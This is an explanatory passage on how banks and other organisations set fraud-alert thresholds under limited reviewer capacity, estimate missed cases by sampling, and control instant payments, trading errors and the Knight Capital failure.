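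The payments company Block, which runs Cash App, had a backlog of about 18,000 monitoring alerts in 2018 and more than 169,000 by 2020. According to NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2025), a settlement with New York's financial regulator, Block had failed to predict how customer growth would affect alerts and staffing. New monitoring tools also increased the number of alerts. Between February 2021 and September 2022, Block took an average of 70 days after an alert to start an investigation and 129 days after an alert to file a suspicious activity report. NYDFS found that the delays had allowed potentially illicit activity to continue. Block paid a $40 million penalty for this and other failings.

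The US deadline for filing suspicious activity reports puts only limited pressure on banks to clear such queues. According to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, the 30-day period starts when a review establishes that the activity is suspicious, so the time an alert spends in the queue doesn't count. Under the manual, banks should still complete reviews within a reasonable time, which depends on the circumstances.

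Congestion may also make reviewers less thorough. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a rational reviewer examines a case only if its estimated risk of error exceeds θ / (κK), where θ is the loss from delaying everyone else in the queue, κ is how effective checking is, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ, so more cases go through unexamined. In one calculation, risky cases become more common, which adds to the congestion and raises the reviewer's cut-off from about 11% to 33%. Real reviewers may behave differently, but if they do follow this rule, the bank has a second threshold that is not in its software settings.

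### Training a model to choose the cases

A fixed pair of thresholds ignores how many cases are already waiting, so it sends people too many in busy periods and too few in quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng (2024) studied this problem on social media in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*. Facebook, for example, reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. Their rule sends a post for review only if the expected benefit outweighs the delay to other posts, estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, it did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion.

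In the field of learning to defer, developers train a model to choose which cases to hand to a person. An older method, rejection learning, has the model hand over cases where it is unsure, regardless of whether the person would do better. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) proposed taking the person's abilities into account. Training tries to minimise the combined penalty for the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the person's errors on the cases it hands over.

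Suppose a fraud model is right about 70% of the time on both account takeovers and scams, while reviewers catch 85% of takeovers and 55% of scams, the rates PixSim assumes. The model should hand over the takeovers and keep the scams, but rejection learning would treat the two groups alike. In the experiments in *Predict Responsibly*, learning to defer was more accurate than rejection learning whatever share of cases the model handed over.

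Early methods for assigning cases to reviewers largely ignored how many cases each reviewer could handle. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) pointed out that these methods would send every case to one fraud analyst if that analyst were better than all the others. Because the best analyst's time is limited, they should get only the hardest cases. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gave each analyst a workload limit and tested the method on fraud alerts. Its alert model flagged either 5% or 15% of honest cases. At 5%, the invented bank would still get 49,950 false alerts a day, about ten times what its staff could review, so a bank needs to choose a threshold even if it has a good method for assigning alerts.

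Saketos and colleagues prove that the best threshold for deferring a case to an expert falls as the backlog grows. In their main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. With these penalties, the best policy never defers an answer that is more than about 69% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. As the queue lengthens, the policy accepts answers that are less likely to be right, and when eight cases are waiting, the queue is full and it accepts every answer.

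The system learns whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. A model that looks accurate in its first few reviews may stop deferring similar cases, and nobody finds out that the early results were lucky. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues assume low accuracy until enough reviews show otherwise. Lykouris and Weng keep one place in the queue for posts whose main value is what the system can learn from them. Some review time therefore has to go to cases that would not otherwise justify it.

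Both papers assume that the human reviewer always gives the right answer. Zhang and colleagues drop that assumption and train a model that tracks how many cases a reviewer has already handled and works within upper and lower workload limits. The model outperformed methods that treat reviewers as equally accurate all day, but the reviewers were simulated with the fatigue curves described above.

It is not yet clear how much an organisation gains from modelling its reviewers when review time is scarce. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) compared a rule that picks the cases where a human reader's input should improve the decision most with a simpler rule that considers the stakes but ignores the reader. The study covered 25 pairings of a reader with a task. When people could review 5% or 10% of cases, the first rule did better in three pairings and tied in 22. At 20% it did better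 in five and worse in two, and at 50% it did better in seven and worse in nine. On this evidence, the simpler rule captures most of the benefit. It also needs less data about individual reviewers, which matters because staff change and most learning-to-defer methods still train on past records, as *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) notes of the methods.

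### Risk, error costs or headcount

The invented bank chose its higher threshold because it had staff for 5,000 reviews. It could have compared the cost of more staff with the cost of missed fraud. Returning to the lower threshold would add 5,794 alerts, and reviewers who spot 80% of the frauds among them would catch another 160. If each review costs €6, the extra reviews would cost €34,764 a day, or about €217 for each additional fraud caught. If stopping a fraud is worth more than that, the bank should hire more reviewers, since its limit of 5,000 is a budget decision that it could change. The answer may depend on who bears the loss. A bank that doesn't have to refund victims could save money by missing frauds that are well worth stopping for its customers.

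US examiners expect banks to start from risk when they set alert thresholds. Under the manual from the FFIEC, a council of US financial regulators, management should be able to explain why its thresholds suit the bank's risks, and should test them periodically. Changes generally need approval from senior management or the officer responsible for anti-money-laundering compliance. Under the examination procedures, alert volume "should not be tailored solely to meet existing staffing levels". The word "solely" means staffing can play some part, and no bank could ignore it entirely.

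According to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), U.S. Bank limited the number of alerts from the six most productive of its 22 monitoring rules. For much of the period the assessment covers, the bank had between 25 and 30 investigators. It had 30 in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts worked was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels".

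The bank knew its limits were excluding suspicious activity because it had been sampling transactions just below them. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed over the past year had led to a suspicious activity report. At the invented bank, only about 3% of the alerts removed by the higher threshold were bad. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a report doesn't prove a crime, but the 50% rate is strong evidence that U.S. Bank was discarding cases well worth investigating. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing in April 2012 and kept the limits.

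When U.S. Bank later re-examined part of the period, it filed 1,528 late reports on more than $318 million of suspicious activity that it had missed because the alerts were suppressed. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty, which also covered other violations.

A threshold can be indefensible for reasons unrelated to staffing. Block used a version of the two-threshold rule for one source of data on bitcoin transfers. Its system raised an alert only when the recipient's wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism, and blocked the transfer automatically only when exposure exceeded 10%. NYDFS objected that any transfer to such wallets is illegal and that Block had no risk analysis to support an alert threshold above zero.

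Regulators can also hold individuals responsible for such choices. FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, U.S. Bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000 for failing to prevent violations that included the capped alerts and the staff shortage.

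## Finding errors among the cases nobody reviewed

U.S. Bank learned what its alert limits were missing by having staff examine transactions that had raised no alert. A bank that never does this knows very little about the cases its software passes. At the higher threshold, the invented bank passes 995,004 transactions a day, of which 400 (0.04%) are frauds. The bank doesn't know about these 400 because its records contain verdicts only on the 4,996 alerts.

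### Selective labels

Researchers call it the selective labels problem when an earlier decision about a case affects whether anyone learns the true answer. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail, the main example in a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues. Courts want to predict whether a defendant would miss a hearing or commit another crime if released, but nobody finds out when the judge keeps the defendant in jail. A court that tests a prediction tool only on released defendants is testing it on people whom judges already considered fairly safe.

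Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) measured it using 1,967 applications that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random in Spain. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of those Monedo had approved in the usual way. In a separate simulation, a lender retrained its model for 500 rounds on the loans it had approved. From its own records, the lender would have estimated that about 1.4% of the loans it accepted would go bad. Among a representative set of new applicants, the figure was about 21%.

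A fraud team learns mostly about the cases it flags, unlike a lender, which learns what happens to the loans it approves. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that verdicts on flagged cases alone cannot put any useful limit on the number missed. For example, two banks could have identical alerts and verdicts even if every unflagged transaction were honest at one and fraudulent at the other. Any calculation based only on the alerts and verdicts would give both banks the same answer. The second bank is implausible, but ruling it out requires information from outside the alerts.

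A high accuracy figure can mean little when it is measured against past decisions. In one task from *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that analyse company data, the agent must find which of 308 couriers steal orders. As the prompt recommended, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used a risk engine's past deactivations and confirmed theft cases as the true answers. The model it built scored 0.932 on AUC, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. That score measures agreement with the old decisions, which were reliable in one direction only.

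### Retraining on reviewers' verdicts

The problem gets worse when a bank trains its next model on what reviewers decided about the last model's alerts. Suppose half of the invented bank's 1,000 daily frauds are account takeovers and half are scams.

1. The model flags 480 takeovers and 120 scams, which together make up the 600 flagged frauds.
2. Reviewers confirm 408 takeovers and 66 scams, if they recognise 85% of the former and 55% of the latter, as PixSim assumes.
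3. The bank labels everything else honest, including the 54 scams that reviewers cleared and the 380 that nobody saw. Scams are half of all fraud but only 14% of the recorded fraud.
4. The next model learns that payments resembling scams are nearly always honest, and scores them lower. If it flags only 60 scams, reviewers confirm 33, and the following model has even fewer to learn from.

The bank's figures would not show the decline, because every recorded fraud came from an alert and measured recall is therefore 100%. Precision might even rise, since reviewers confirm takeovers more readily.

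*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) simulated an insurer that always investigates the claim its model considers most likely to be fraudulent. Each claim had two characteristics, measured from 0 to 1, and both had a true weight of 1. The insurer initially believed the weights were 2 and 1. It always chose claims with both characteristics at their maximum, and such claims can reveal only the sum of the weights. In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, its estimates settled on the wrong values.

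The estimates should end up near 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the correct total, so the model predicts well for every claim the insurer investigates. For a claim with only the second characteristic, it predicts a 62% chance of fraud when the true chance is 73%. Fraud is far rarer than this in practice, but the same error can occur at any fraud rate if the investigated claims are too alike.

One correction is to treat unconfirmed cases as unlabelled instead of honest. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) assumes that every fraud has the same chance, η, of escaping confirmation. The recorded fraud rate is then (1 − η) times the true rate. In the example, 526 of the 1,000 frauds escape, so a bank that somehow knew η could divide the number of confirmed frauds by 0.474 and recover the right total. But the blind spot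 arises because 87% of scams escape and only 18% of takeovers do, which violates the assumption, so the bank would estimate 861 takeovers and 139 scams when there are 500 of each.

Correcting for missing outcomes seems to help more with measuring a model than with training it. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly assigned random outcomes to refused applicants, based on a prior estimate of each applicant's risk. On Monedo's data, this cut the typical error in estimating the model's AUC from 0.123 to 0.011. Their best training method lowered the share of bad loans among accepted applicants only from 23.9% to 22.1%. In simulations, even poor prior estimates gave better measurements than ignoring the refused applicants.

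### What a random sample can establish

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of passed transactions. If the invented bank investigated 3,000 of the 995,004, the sample would contain 1.2 frauds on average. The chance that it would contain none is (1 − 0.0004)^3,000, or about 30%.

If the bank finds none, it can calculate the highest fraud rate that is still reasonably compatible with that result. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which an empty sample of n cases would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

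Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 3,000 cases the bound is about 0.1%, or up to 993 missed frauds a day. Recall could then be as low as 600 / (600 + 993), or 38%, even if reviewers recognised every flagged fraud. An executive told only that "3,000 checks found nothing" would probably assume recall was much higher.

Larger samples lower the upper bound on missed frauds only slowly. Ruling out 500 or more takes about 6,000 checks that find no fraud. But 400 frauds were in fact missed, so a sample that size would probably contain two or three, and the bound would be above 500. Showing that the total is below 500 would take roughly 120,000 reviews, or 24 days' work for the whole team. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that choosing cases cleverly can't avoid the need for large samples like this if the guarantee has to hold wherever the missed cases lie.

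A bank that has some idea where the missed frauds are can get a better estimate from the same number of reviews. The 5,794 transactions between the lower and higher thresholds contain 200 of the missed frauds, and the other 200 are spread over 989,210 lower-scoring transactions. Stratified sampling draws separately from each group. A standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes each group's share of the sample proportional to N × √(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its fraud rate. The third design below assumes that the bank can use further information, such as whether the payee is new, to pick out 50,000 of the lower-scoring transactions that contain 150 frauds.

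| Design | Reviews in each group | Frauds found on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 3,000 | 1.2 | 364 |
| Two groups | 210 near the threshold, 2,790 elsewhere | 7.8 | 276 |
| Three groups | 298 near the threshold, 771 with the further warning sign, 1,931 elsewhere | 12.7 | 194 |

The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 400. A simple random sample would need about 10,500 reviews to match the third design. The bank has to guess the fraud rates in advance to divide up the reviews. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the bank samples every group at random and weights the results correctly.

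In the two-group design, each fraud found near the threshold stands for about 28 transactions, while each one found elsewhere stands for about 355, so most of the uncertainty comes from the low-scoring transactions. If the bank split its reviews equally between the two groups, it would find about 52 frauds, but its estimate of the total would be no better than the simple random sample's. The bank therefore needs different samples for finding the most frauds and for estimating how many remain.

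All these calculations assume that reviewers recognise fraud when they see it. If they recognise 80% of it, the bound from a sample of 3,000 in which they find no fraud rises from 993 missed frauds to about 1,240. The bank must also finalise its model before it looks at the sample. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari point out that cases used to design a filter cannot also be used to certify it, so if the bank retrains the model on the frauds it finds, it needs a new sample.

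Samples also go out of date. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* simulated continuous random audits on public datasets with known outcomes. One test allowed at most 2% fraud among automatically approved online payments. On one day, 6,643 earlier audits had found 85 frauds. If fraud had not changed since those audits, the upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, which was within the limit, so the software could approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Of those, 41 (1.48%) were fraudulent.

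Auditing too little or too much increased the share of payments that people reviewed, from 23.2% with a 10% audit rate to 27.0% with 5% and 37.6% with 30%. When the permitted fraud rate was 0.1%, the evidence never justified approving any of these payments automatically. The invented bank's fraud rate of 0.04% is below that limit, but the bank would have trouble proving it.

### Testing just below the threshold

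In below-the-line testing, investigators examine a sample of activity that fell just short of raising an alert. If much of it is suspicious, the threshold is too high. In above-the-line testing, they examine alerts just over the threshold, and if nearly all are harmless, the bank may be able to raise the threshold. HKMA's *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), a review by Hong Kong's banking regulator, lists both among the methods banks commonly used. The banks reviewed their monitoring systems every 12 to 24 months.

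Such tests find errors efficiently. At the invented bank, 200 reviews of transactions just below the threshold would find about seven frauds, whereas 200 reviews of randomly chosen passed transactions would probably find none. The tests also suit crimes designed to avoid a known limit. *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of launderers who split up cash to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit.

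Samples from just below the alert threshold can't detect fraud that scores far below it, or activity that another rule excludes. U.S. Bank's tests exposed the effect of its alert limits, but according to FinCEN, the bank also had a rule that blocked new alerts on any account that had generated one in the past 90 days, however suspicious the new activity was. A 2013 review of three monitoring rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 "productive" alerts. Transfers that non-customers made at its branches through a large money transmitter never entered the monitoring system. A sample from just below the alert limits would have missed both problems. To find the transfers, the bank would have had to sample its payment records rather than data from the monitoring software.

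Banks can also sample alerts that software has closed. One bank in the Hong Kong review automatically dismissed low-risk alerts, had staff check a sample, and tracked the percentage wrongly dismissed. This measures errors among closed alerts, but not among transactions that never raised one.

### Giving every case some chance of review

With a fixed threshold, a transaction that scores just below it has no chance of review. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the conditions for estimating performance exactly from selected cases. Every type of case needs some chance of having its outcome observed, a condition called overlap. The selection must also depend only on recorded information. If investigators choose cases partly on unrecorded hunches, researchers may be able to calculate only a range for performance.

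Randomised routing deliberately creates overlap. The invented bank could send a random one in 1,000 of its unflagged transactions to reviewers, so each fraud found would stand for 1,000 transactions. Over 30 days, the bank could expect to find 12 frauds in about 29,850 of these reviews. Unlike an audit weeks later, a review that holds the payment can also prevent the loss. But the policy adds 995 reviews a day to a team with room for four more, and it delays 995 customers who are nearly all honest.

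Revelas and colleagues tested a version that concentrates on suspicious cases. Their simulated insurer chose claims at random, with each claim's chance of selection proportional to its predicted probability of fraud. It reviewed more varied claims and learned the correct weights. However, the insurer already knew the general form of the relationship between the claims and fraud, and the researchers have not proved that the method always works. An established alternative, Thompson sampling, divided claims into 50 groups and favoured those that might have the most fraud. It rarely chose low-risk groups and so learned about them slowly, which makes it a poor way to investigate a blind spot.

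An organisation can also let through a random sample of the cases it would normally refuse, as Monedo did. This reveals honest people whom the software turns away, which no sample of passed cases can do. It can be expensive, as Monedo's 66% rate of bad loans suggests, and a bank could hardly justify releasing payments it suspects are going to criminals.

None of this helps if reviewers can't recognise the truth. Random routing would show the invented bank's staff more scams, but they would still clear 45% of them. In medicine, the truth may be impossible to obtain. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies neurological patients whose treatment determines whether anyone observes their recovery. It uses experts' estimates of what would have happened, which it describes as imperfect. Verdicts on money laundering are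 similarly weak because they usually record only a suspicion.

### Complaints and police inquiries

Victims' complaints, police inquiries and successful appeals can expose missed cases without any review by the bank. They don't depend on the model's score, so they can reveal a type of fraud that the model has stopped flagging. But they arrive late and cover only some of the cases.

Basketball is a clear example of what partial reports can establish. The NBA reviews every foul called in the last two minutes of close games, but lists only the uncalled incidents that its reviewers consider important. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Missed Fouls under Selective Review*, examined the reports on 223 games from the 2015–16 season, which contained 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones. Referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 true fouls, or 78%. If the league listed only 60% of the missed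 fouls, referees called 68% of true fouls, and if it listed 30%, they called 51%. The counts don't give a useful minimum, because in principle every uncalled contact could have been a foul.

The same calculation applies to complaints. Suppose that victims of a quarter of the invented bank's 400 missed frauds complain. Counting 600 flagged frauds and 100 complaints gives a recall of 86%, but the true recall is 60%. The types of complaint are more informative than the total. If victims of scams and takeovers are equally likely to complain, 95 of the 100 complaints will concern scams, although scams make up only 14% of the fraud in the bank's training data. That difference would give a manager good reason to investigate.

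Complaints help much less with money laundering because, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* notes, it has no direct victims. Banks also receive little feedback on the reports they file. A police inquiry about a customer whose account never triggered an alert is a good reason to re-examine that account and similar ones. But the police ask about people they already suspect, so a lack of inquiries does not show that a bank has caught every launderer.

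## Payments and trades that complete before a person can act

Complaints and audits reach a bank after the money has gone. On card networks, instant payment systems and stock exchanges, even an analyst watching the screen is usually too late to stop an individual transaction. Some of these systems rely on limits staff set beforehand, some ask the customer to confirm, and a few let a bank hold the transaction while someone investigates.

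### Accepting, declining or questioning a card payment

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys €60 of groceries by card. Twenty minutes later, someone uses her card number to order a €900 phone online. The online shop's payment company sends an authorisation request through the card network to the bank that issued the card, and the bank has to answer within seconds.

Much of the information behind the score exists before the payment request arrives. Banks and card networks continually update figures for each card, such as its spending in the past hour, its usual amounts and the kinds of shop where the owner uses it. The request adds the amount, the shop and, for online purchases, details of the device. The bank applies its rules to the resulting score and to facts such as whether the account has enough money, then accepts or declines the payment.

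For an online purchase, the bank can also require the cardholder to approve the payment in its app or enter a one-time code, usually before the shop sends the authorisation request. EU and UK rules require two kinds of proof, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint, for many online payments. They exempt some payments that software rates as low-risk, so the score also affects which customers the bank asks. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) cites a review which found that the UK rules had reduced fraud but made paying more burdensome. The UK government plans to revoke them so that the FCA can write rules that focus more on results.

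Asking the cardholder to confirm a payment works because she already knows whether she is making the purchase, while an analyst would have to find out. It fails when a scammer has persuaded her to approve the payment.

Analysts review payments after the bank has approved or declined them. They contact cardholders about suspicious payments, block stolen cards and unblock the cards of honest customers whose payments the software declined. They also record which payments were fraudulent and write new rules, so a theft at two o'clock may lead the bank to decline similar payments by the evening.

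Human reviewers can sometimes still limit the loss after a card payment is authorised, because authorisation only reserves the money. The banks usually settle a day or more later, and the cardholder's bank can often reclaim a disputed payment from the shop's bank. A shop can prevent the loss altogether if it checks a suspicious order before posting the goods, but gift-card codes sold by email are delivered within seconds, which leaves little time for a check.

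### Ten seconds for an instant transfer

An instant transfer has no such gap between approval and settlement. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/886*, gives banks ten seconds to complete the transfer after the payer's bank receives the order. In that time, the payer's bank must check that the money is there, reserve or debit it, and send the payment to the payee's bank, which must make the money available and confirm that it has done so. If no confirmation arrives within the ten seconds, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account.

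Banks in the euro area have had to offer instant euro transfers since 9 October 2025. Banks in other EU countries have until July 2027 to let customers send them, with some exceptions outside business hours.

The regulation's ten-second limit does not cover the payer's own decision, so she can take as long as she likes to consider the result of the bank's name check. The bank checks the payee's name after she enters the details and before it lets her authorise the payment. If the name almost matches, the bank shows her the name on the account. If it doesn't match, the bank warns her that the money may go to somebody else.

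Checking the payee's name against the name on the account should catch mistyped account numbers and fraudsters who pose as a builder the payer knows but use an account in another name. It can't help if the scammer has given the payer the account holder's real name. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit payments in bulk, such as a payroll.

Customers can also set their own limits in advance. If a customer chooses a maximum of €500 per instant payment, the bank must not execute an order for €4,800. But the regulation's preamble says that she should be able to lift the limit at any time "with immediate effect", so a scammer who can talk her into making the payment can probably talk her into raising the limit first. A waiting period before a higher limit took effect would protect her better, but it would also delay a customer who urgently needed to pay a garage.

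### Screening customers instead of payments

Banks must not make money available to people whose assets the EU has frozen. Many used to comply by checking the payer and payee of every transfer against the sanctions list. According to the regulation's preamble, this flagged a very large number of payments, most of which turned out not to involve anyone on the list. Staff could investigate flagged ordinary transfers, but they couldn't investigate instant payments within the ten seconds allowed, so banks rejected any that were flagged.

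The regulation replaced this arrangement in January 2025. Each bank must now check at least once every calendar day whether any of its customers are subject to an asset freeze, and must check again immediately after a new or amended freeze takes effect. Neither bank may repeat this check on the payer or payee while an instant payment is under way.

Suppose a customer shares his name with a sanctioned businessman and makes 30 instant payments a month. Under the old method, the bank might flag and reject all 30. Under the new one, software flags the customer, an employee compares the two men's dates of birth, and the bank can record that he is a different person. The employee has hours to check, and her decision applies to all his later payments until his details or the sanctions list change.

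The change also makes each bank depend on the other to screen its own customers properly. The payer's bank no longer checks the payee's name against the EU's asset freezes. Under the regulation, the maximum fine for a company that breaks the screening rules must be at least 10% of annual turnover. There may still be a short gap between a new freeze taking effect and banks finishing their screening.

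The ban on screening during a payment covers only EU asset freezes and EU prohibitions on providing funds to particular people. Banks may still act on individual payments to comply with other sanctions or with money-laundering law, so some honest payments will still fail. The law firm HFW described daily customer screening as well established in the UK but expected EU firms to need substantial changes to their systems. It is not yet clear how well the rule works in the EU. Banks must report the share of payments they reject because of asset freezes, and the European Commission must evaluate the rule by October 2028.

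### Up to four business days to investigate

UK law gives banks more time to deliver a payment when they suspect a scam. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*, a bank normally has until the end of the next business day to deliver a payment, although the UK's Faster Payments system usually takes seconds. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects a scam has been able to wait until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. HM Treasury describes this as a delay of up to 72 hours, presumably counting the three business days added to the normal limit.

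If a customer orders a payment on a Thursday, the bank must ordinarily make it by the end of Friday. To delay it beyond then, the bank must by that deadline have established reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer brought about the payment through fraud or dishonesty. It must also have told her about the delay, the reasons for it and anything she needs to do, unless the law forbids telling her. It then has until the end of the following Wednesday to contact her or others, such as the police or the payee's bank, and decide whether to pay.

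The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how banks should use the power to delay payments. Reasonable grounds for suspicion need an objective basis in fact, which can include the output of fraud software, but an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious. The bank must pay as soon as it has established that it should, and can't make a policy of waiting until the fourth day. The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the payer initiates, so it excludes ordinary card purchases.

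The law lets a bank hold a paused payment for longer, but it doesn't stop the payment in the first place. If the bank's software passes a payment and the money leaves in five seconds, the bank can no longer delay it, even if an analyst later finds strong grounds for suspicion.

A delay also gives the bank time to change the customer's mind. Some firms told the FCA that if they simply refused a payment, a customer who trusted the scammer might send it through another provider. The FCA's final guidance says the rules don't prevent a bank from trying to dissuade the customer from paying.

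The extra days probably help most when the scammer relies on rushing the victim. PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026) reports that 43% of scam victims pay within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. Someone who paid within an hour might realise by the next morning that it was a scam, but a phone call from the bank may not be enough to convince someone who has exchanged messages with a supposed fiancé for two months.

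### Scams prevented and honest payments held up

Delays can also harm honest customers. Some firms told the FCA that when a bank delays a shopper's direct payment from their account to a merchant, the merchant may assume the payment has failed and not send the goods, even though the money arrives days later. The bank must cover interest and charges that result directly from the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, but not wider losses, such as a missed investment.

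Whether the delays are worth it depends heavily on precision. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) cites almost half a million scams over Faster Payments in 2025, worth £460.9 million, or a little over £900 each. (APP, or authorised push payment, scams are those in which the victim authorises the transfer.) Suppose that each scam costs £900 and that staff stop 55% of the scams among the payments they hold, the rate that PixSim assumes. Ignoring staff costs, the results are:

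| Share of held payments that are scams | Honest payments delayed for each scam stopped | Delay breaks even if each honest customer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89 | £10 |
| 12% | 13 | £68 |
| 50% | 2 | £495 |

At 2%, the policy does more harm than good if the delay costs an honest customer more than £10 on average. A few hours' wait for a payment to a friend may cost nothing, but a late deposit on a flat can cost hundreds of pounds. A bank could reasonably use a weak signal to hold a payment for an hour, but require much stronger evidence before holding it until Wednesday.

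Banks, however, have some reason to hold too many payments. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these scams, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. A missed scam can therefore cost the sending bank hundreds of pounds, while it owes only interest and charges for delaying a customer's payment. But the FCA also expects banks to minimise the effect on legitimate payments.

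There is little evidence on how the power to delay payments works in practice. The FCA's guidance asks firms to record the reason for each delay, its length and whether the payment went through, and says the regulator planned to collect data. HM Treasury's consultation, published almost two years later, mentions the power but does not say how often banks use it.

Frontier Economics' evaluation, which the payments regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of scams over Faster Payments was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. But the evaluation covered the reimbursement requirement and the publication of data on firms' performance, and a Frontier presentation lists the power to delay payments as out of scope. The reimbursement requirement and the delay power came into force within the same month, so we can't tell from the fall how much the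 delay power contributed.

Fraud fell most at the firms that had suffered the most beforehand, which fits Frontier's view that reimbursement gave them a reason to improve. Delaying payments may have been one way they did so. Frontier estimated that the policies added £44 million to £56 million a year to firms' costs, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

That benefit became less certain when Frontier included scams that victims had yet to report and a rise in international scams, which the reimbursement requirement doesn't cover. It assumed that unreported scams would decline in line with reported ones and that the policies had caused the rise in international scams. The result then ranged from a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million. Frontier thought the true figure was probably positive, because scams would otherwise have grown. It found that stronger controls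 appeared to have made it harder for customers to pay in some cases, but it couldn't put a value on that harm.

Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that losses to authorised scams rose 22% to £316 million in the first half of 2026, according to the trade body UK Finance. The rise doesn't show that delays have failed, because UK Finance counts scams when firms close the claims, and some of the payments may have been made much earlier. A fair test would compare similar suspicious payments that banks did and didn't delay, and count both the scams stopped and the honest customers harmed by the delays.

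### Limits, stop switches and halts in trading

The fastest trading firms send orders too quickly for a person to approve each one. The first protection is a pre-trade limit, which software checks before an order reaches the exchange. If a trader means to sell 1,000 shares at €50 but types 100,000, a limit of €1 million per order will block the resulting €5 million order.

Other pre-trade limits reject orders priced far from the current market price, or cap how much a firm can commit across all its orders. The firm-wide caps matter because a software fault can produce many orders that each look normal.

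A stop switch, often called a kill switch, cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. A person can press it, or software can trigger it when losses pass a set amount. It doesn't undo completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it has bought and must deliver whatever it has sold.

Exchanges can also halt trading for everybody. In the United States, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%, unless the drop happens after 3:25 p.m. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% halt took effect on four days in March 2020. Separate rules set a moving price band for each share and pause trading in that share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

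A trading halt gives people time to check prices and reconsider their orders. But price movements trigger it, whatever their cause, and it may come too late for the firm whose software is at fault, or may not come at all.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a mistake in one software update caused the firm to lose more than $460 million.

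Knight's order router took a large "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until it had bought or sold the full amount. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had relied on a counter to stop sending orders. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't retest Power Peg.

In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to do so.

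The programme began on 1 August. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer had a working counter. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in unintended purchases across 80 stocks and about $3.15 billion in unintended sales across 74 others.

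In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. A market-wide halt would have been little use because Knight was buying some shares and selling others, so the effects would have largely cancelled out in an index.

Knight's limits didn't stop the router. The unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the position grew at an even pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Another control restricted the prices of orders, but it didn't apply to these 212 orders because Knight had received them before the market opened. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

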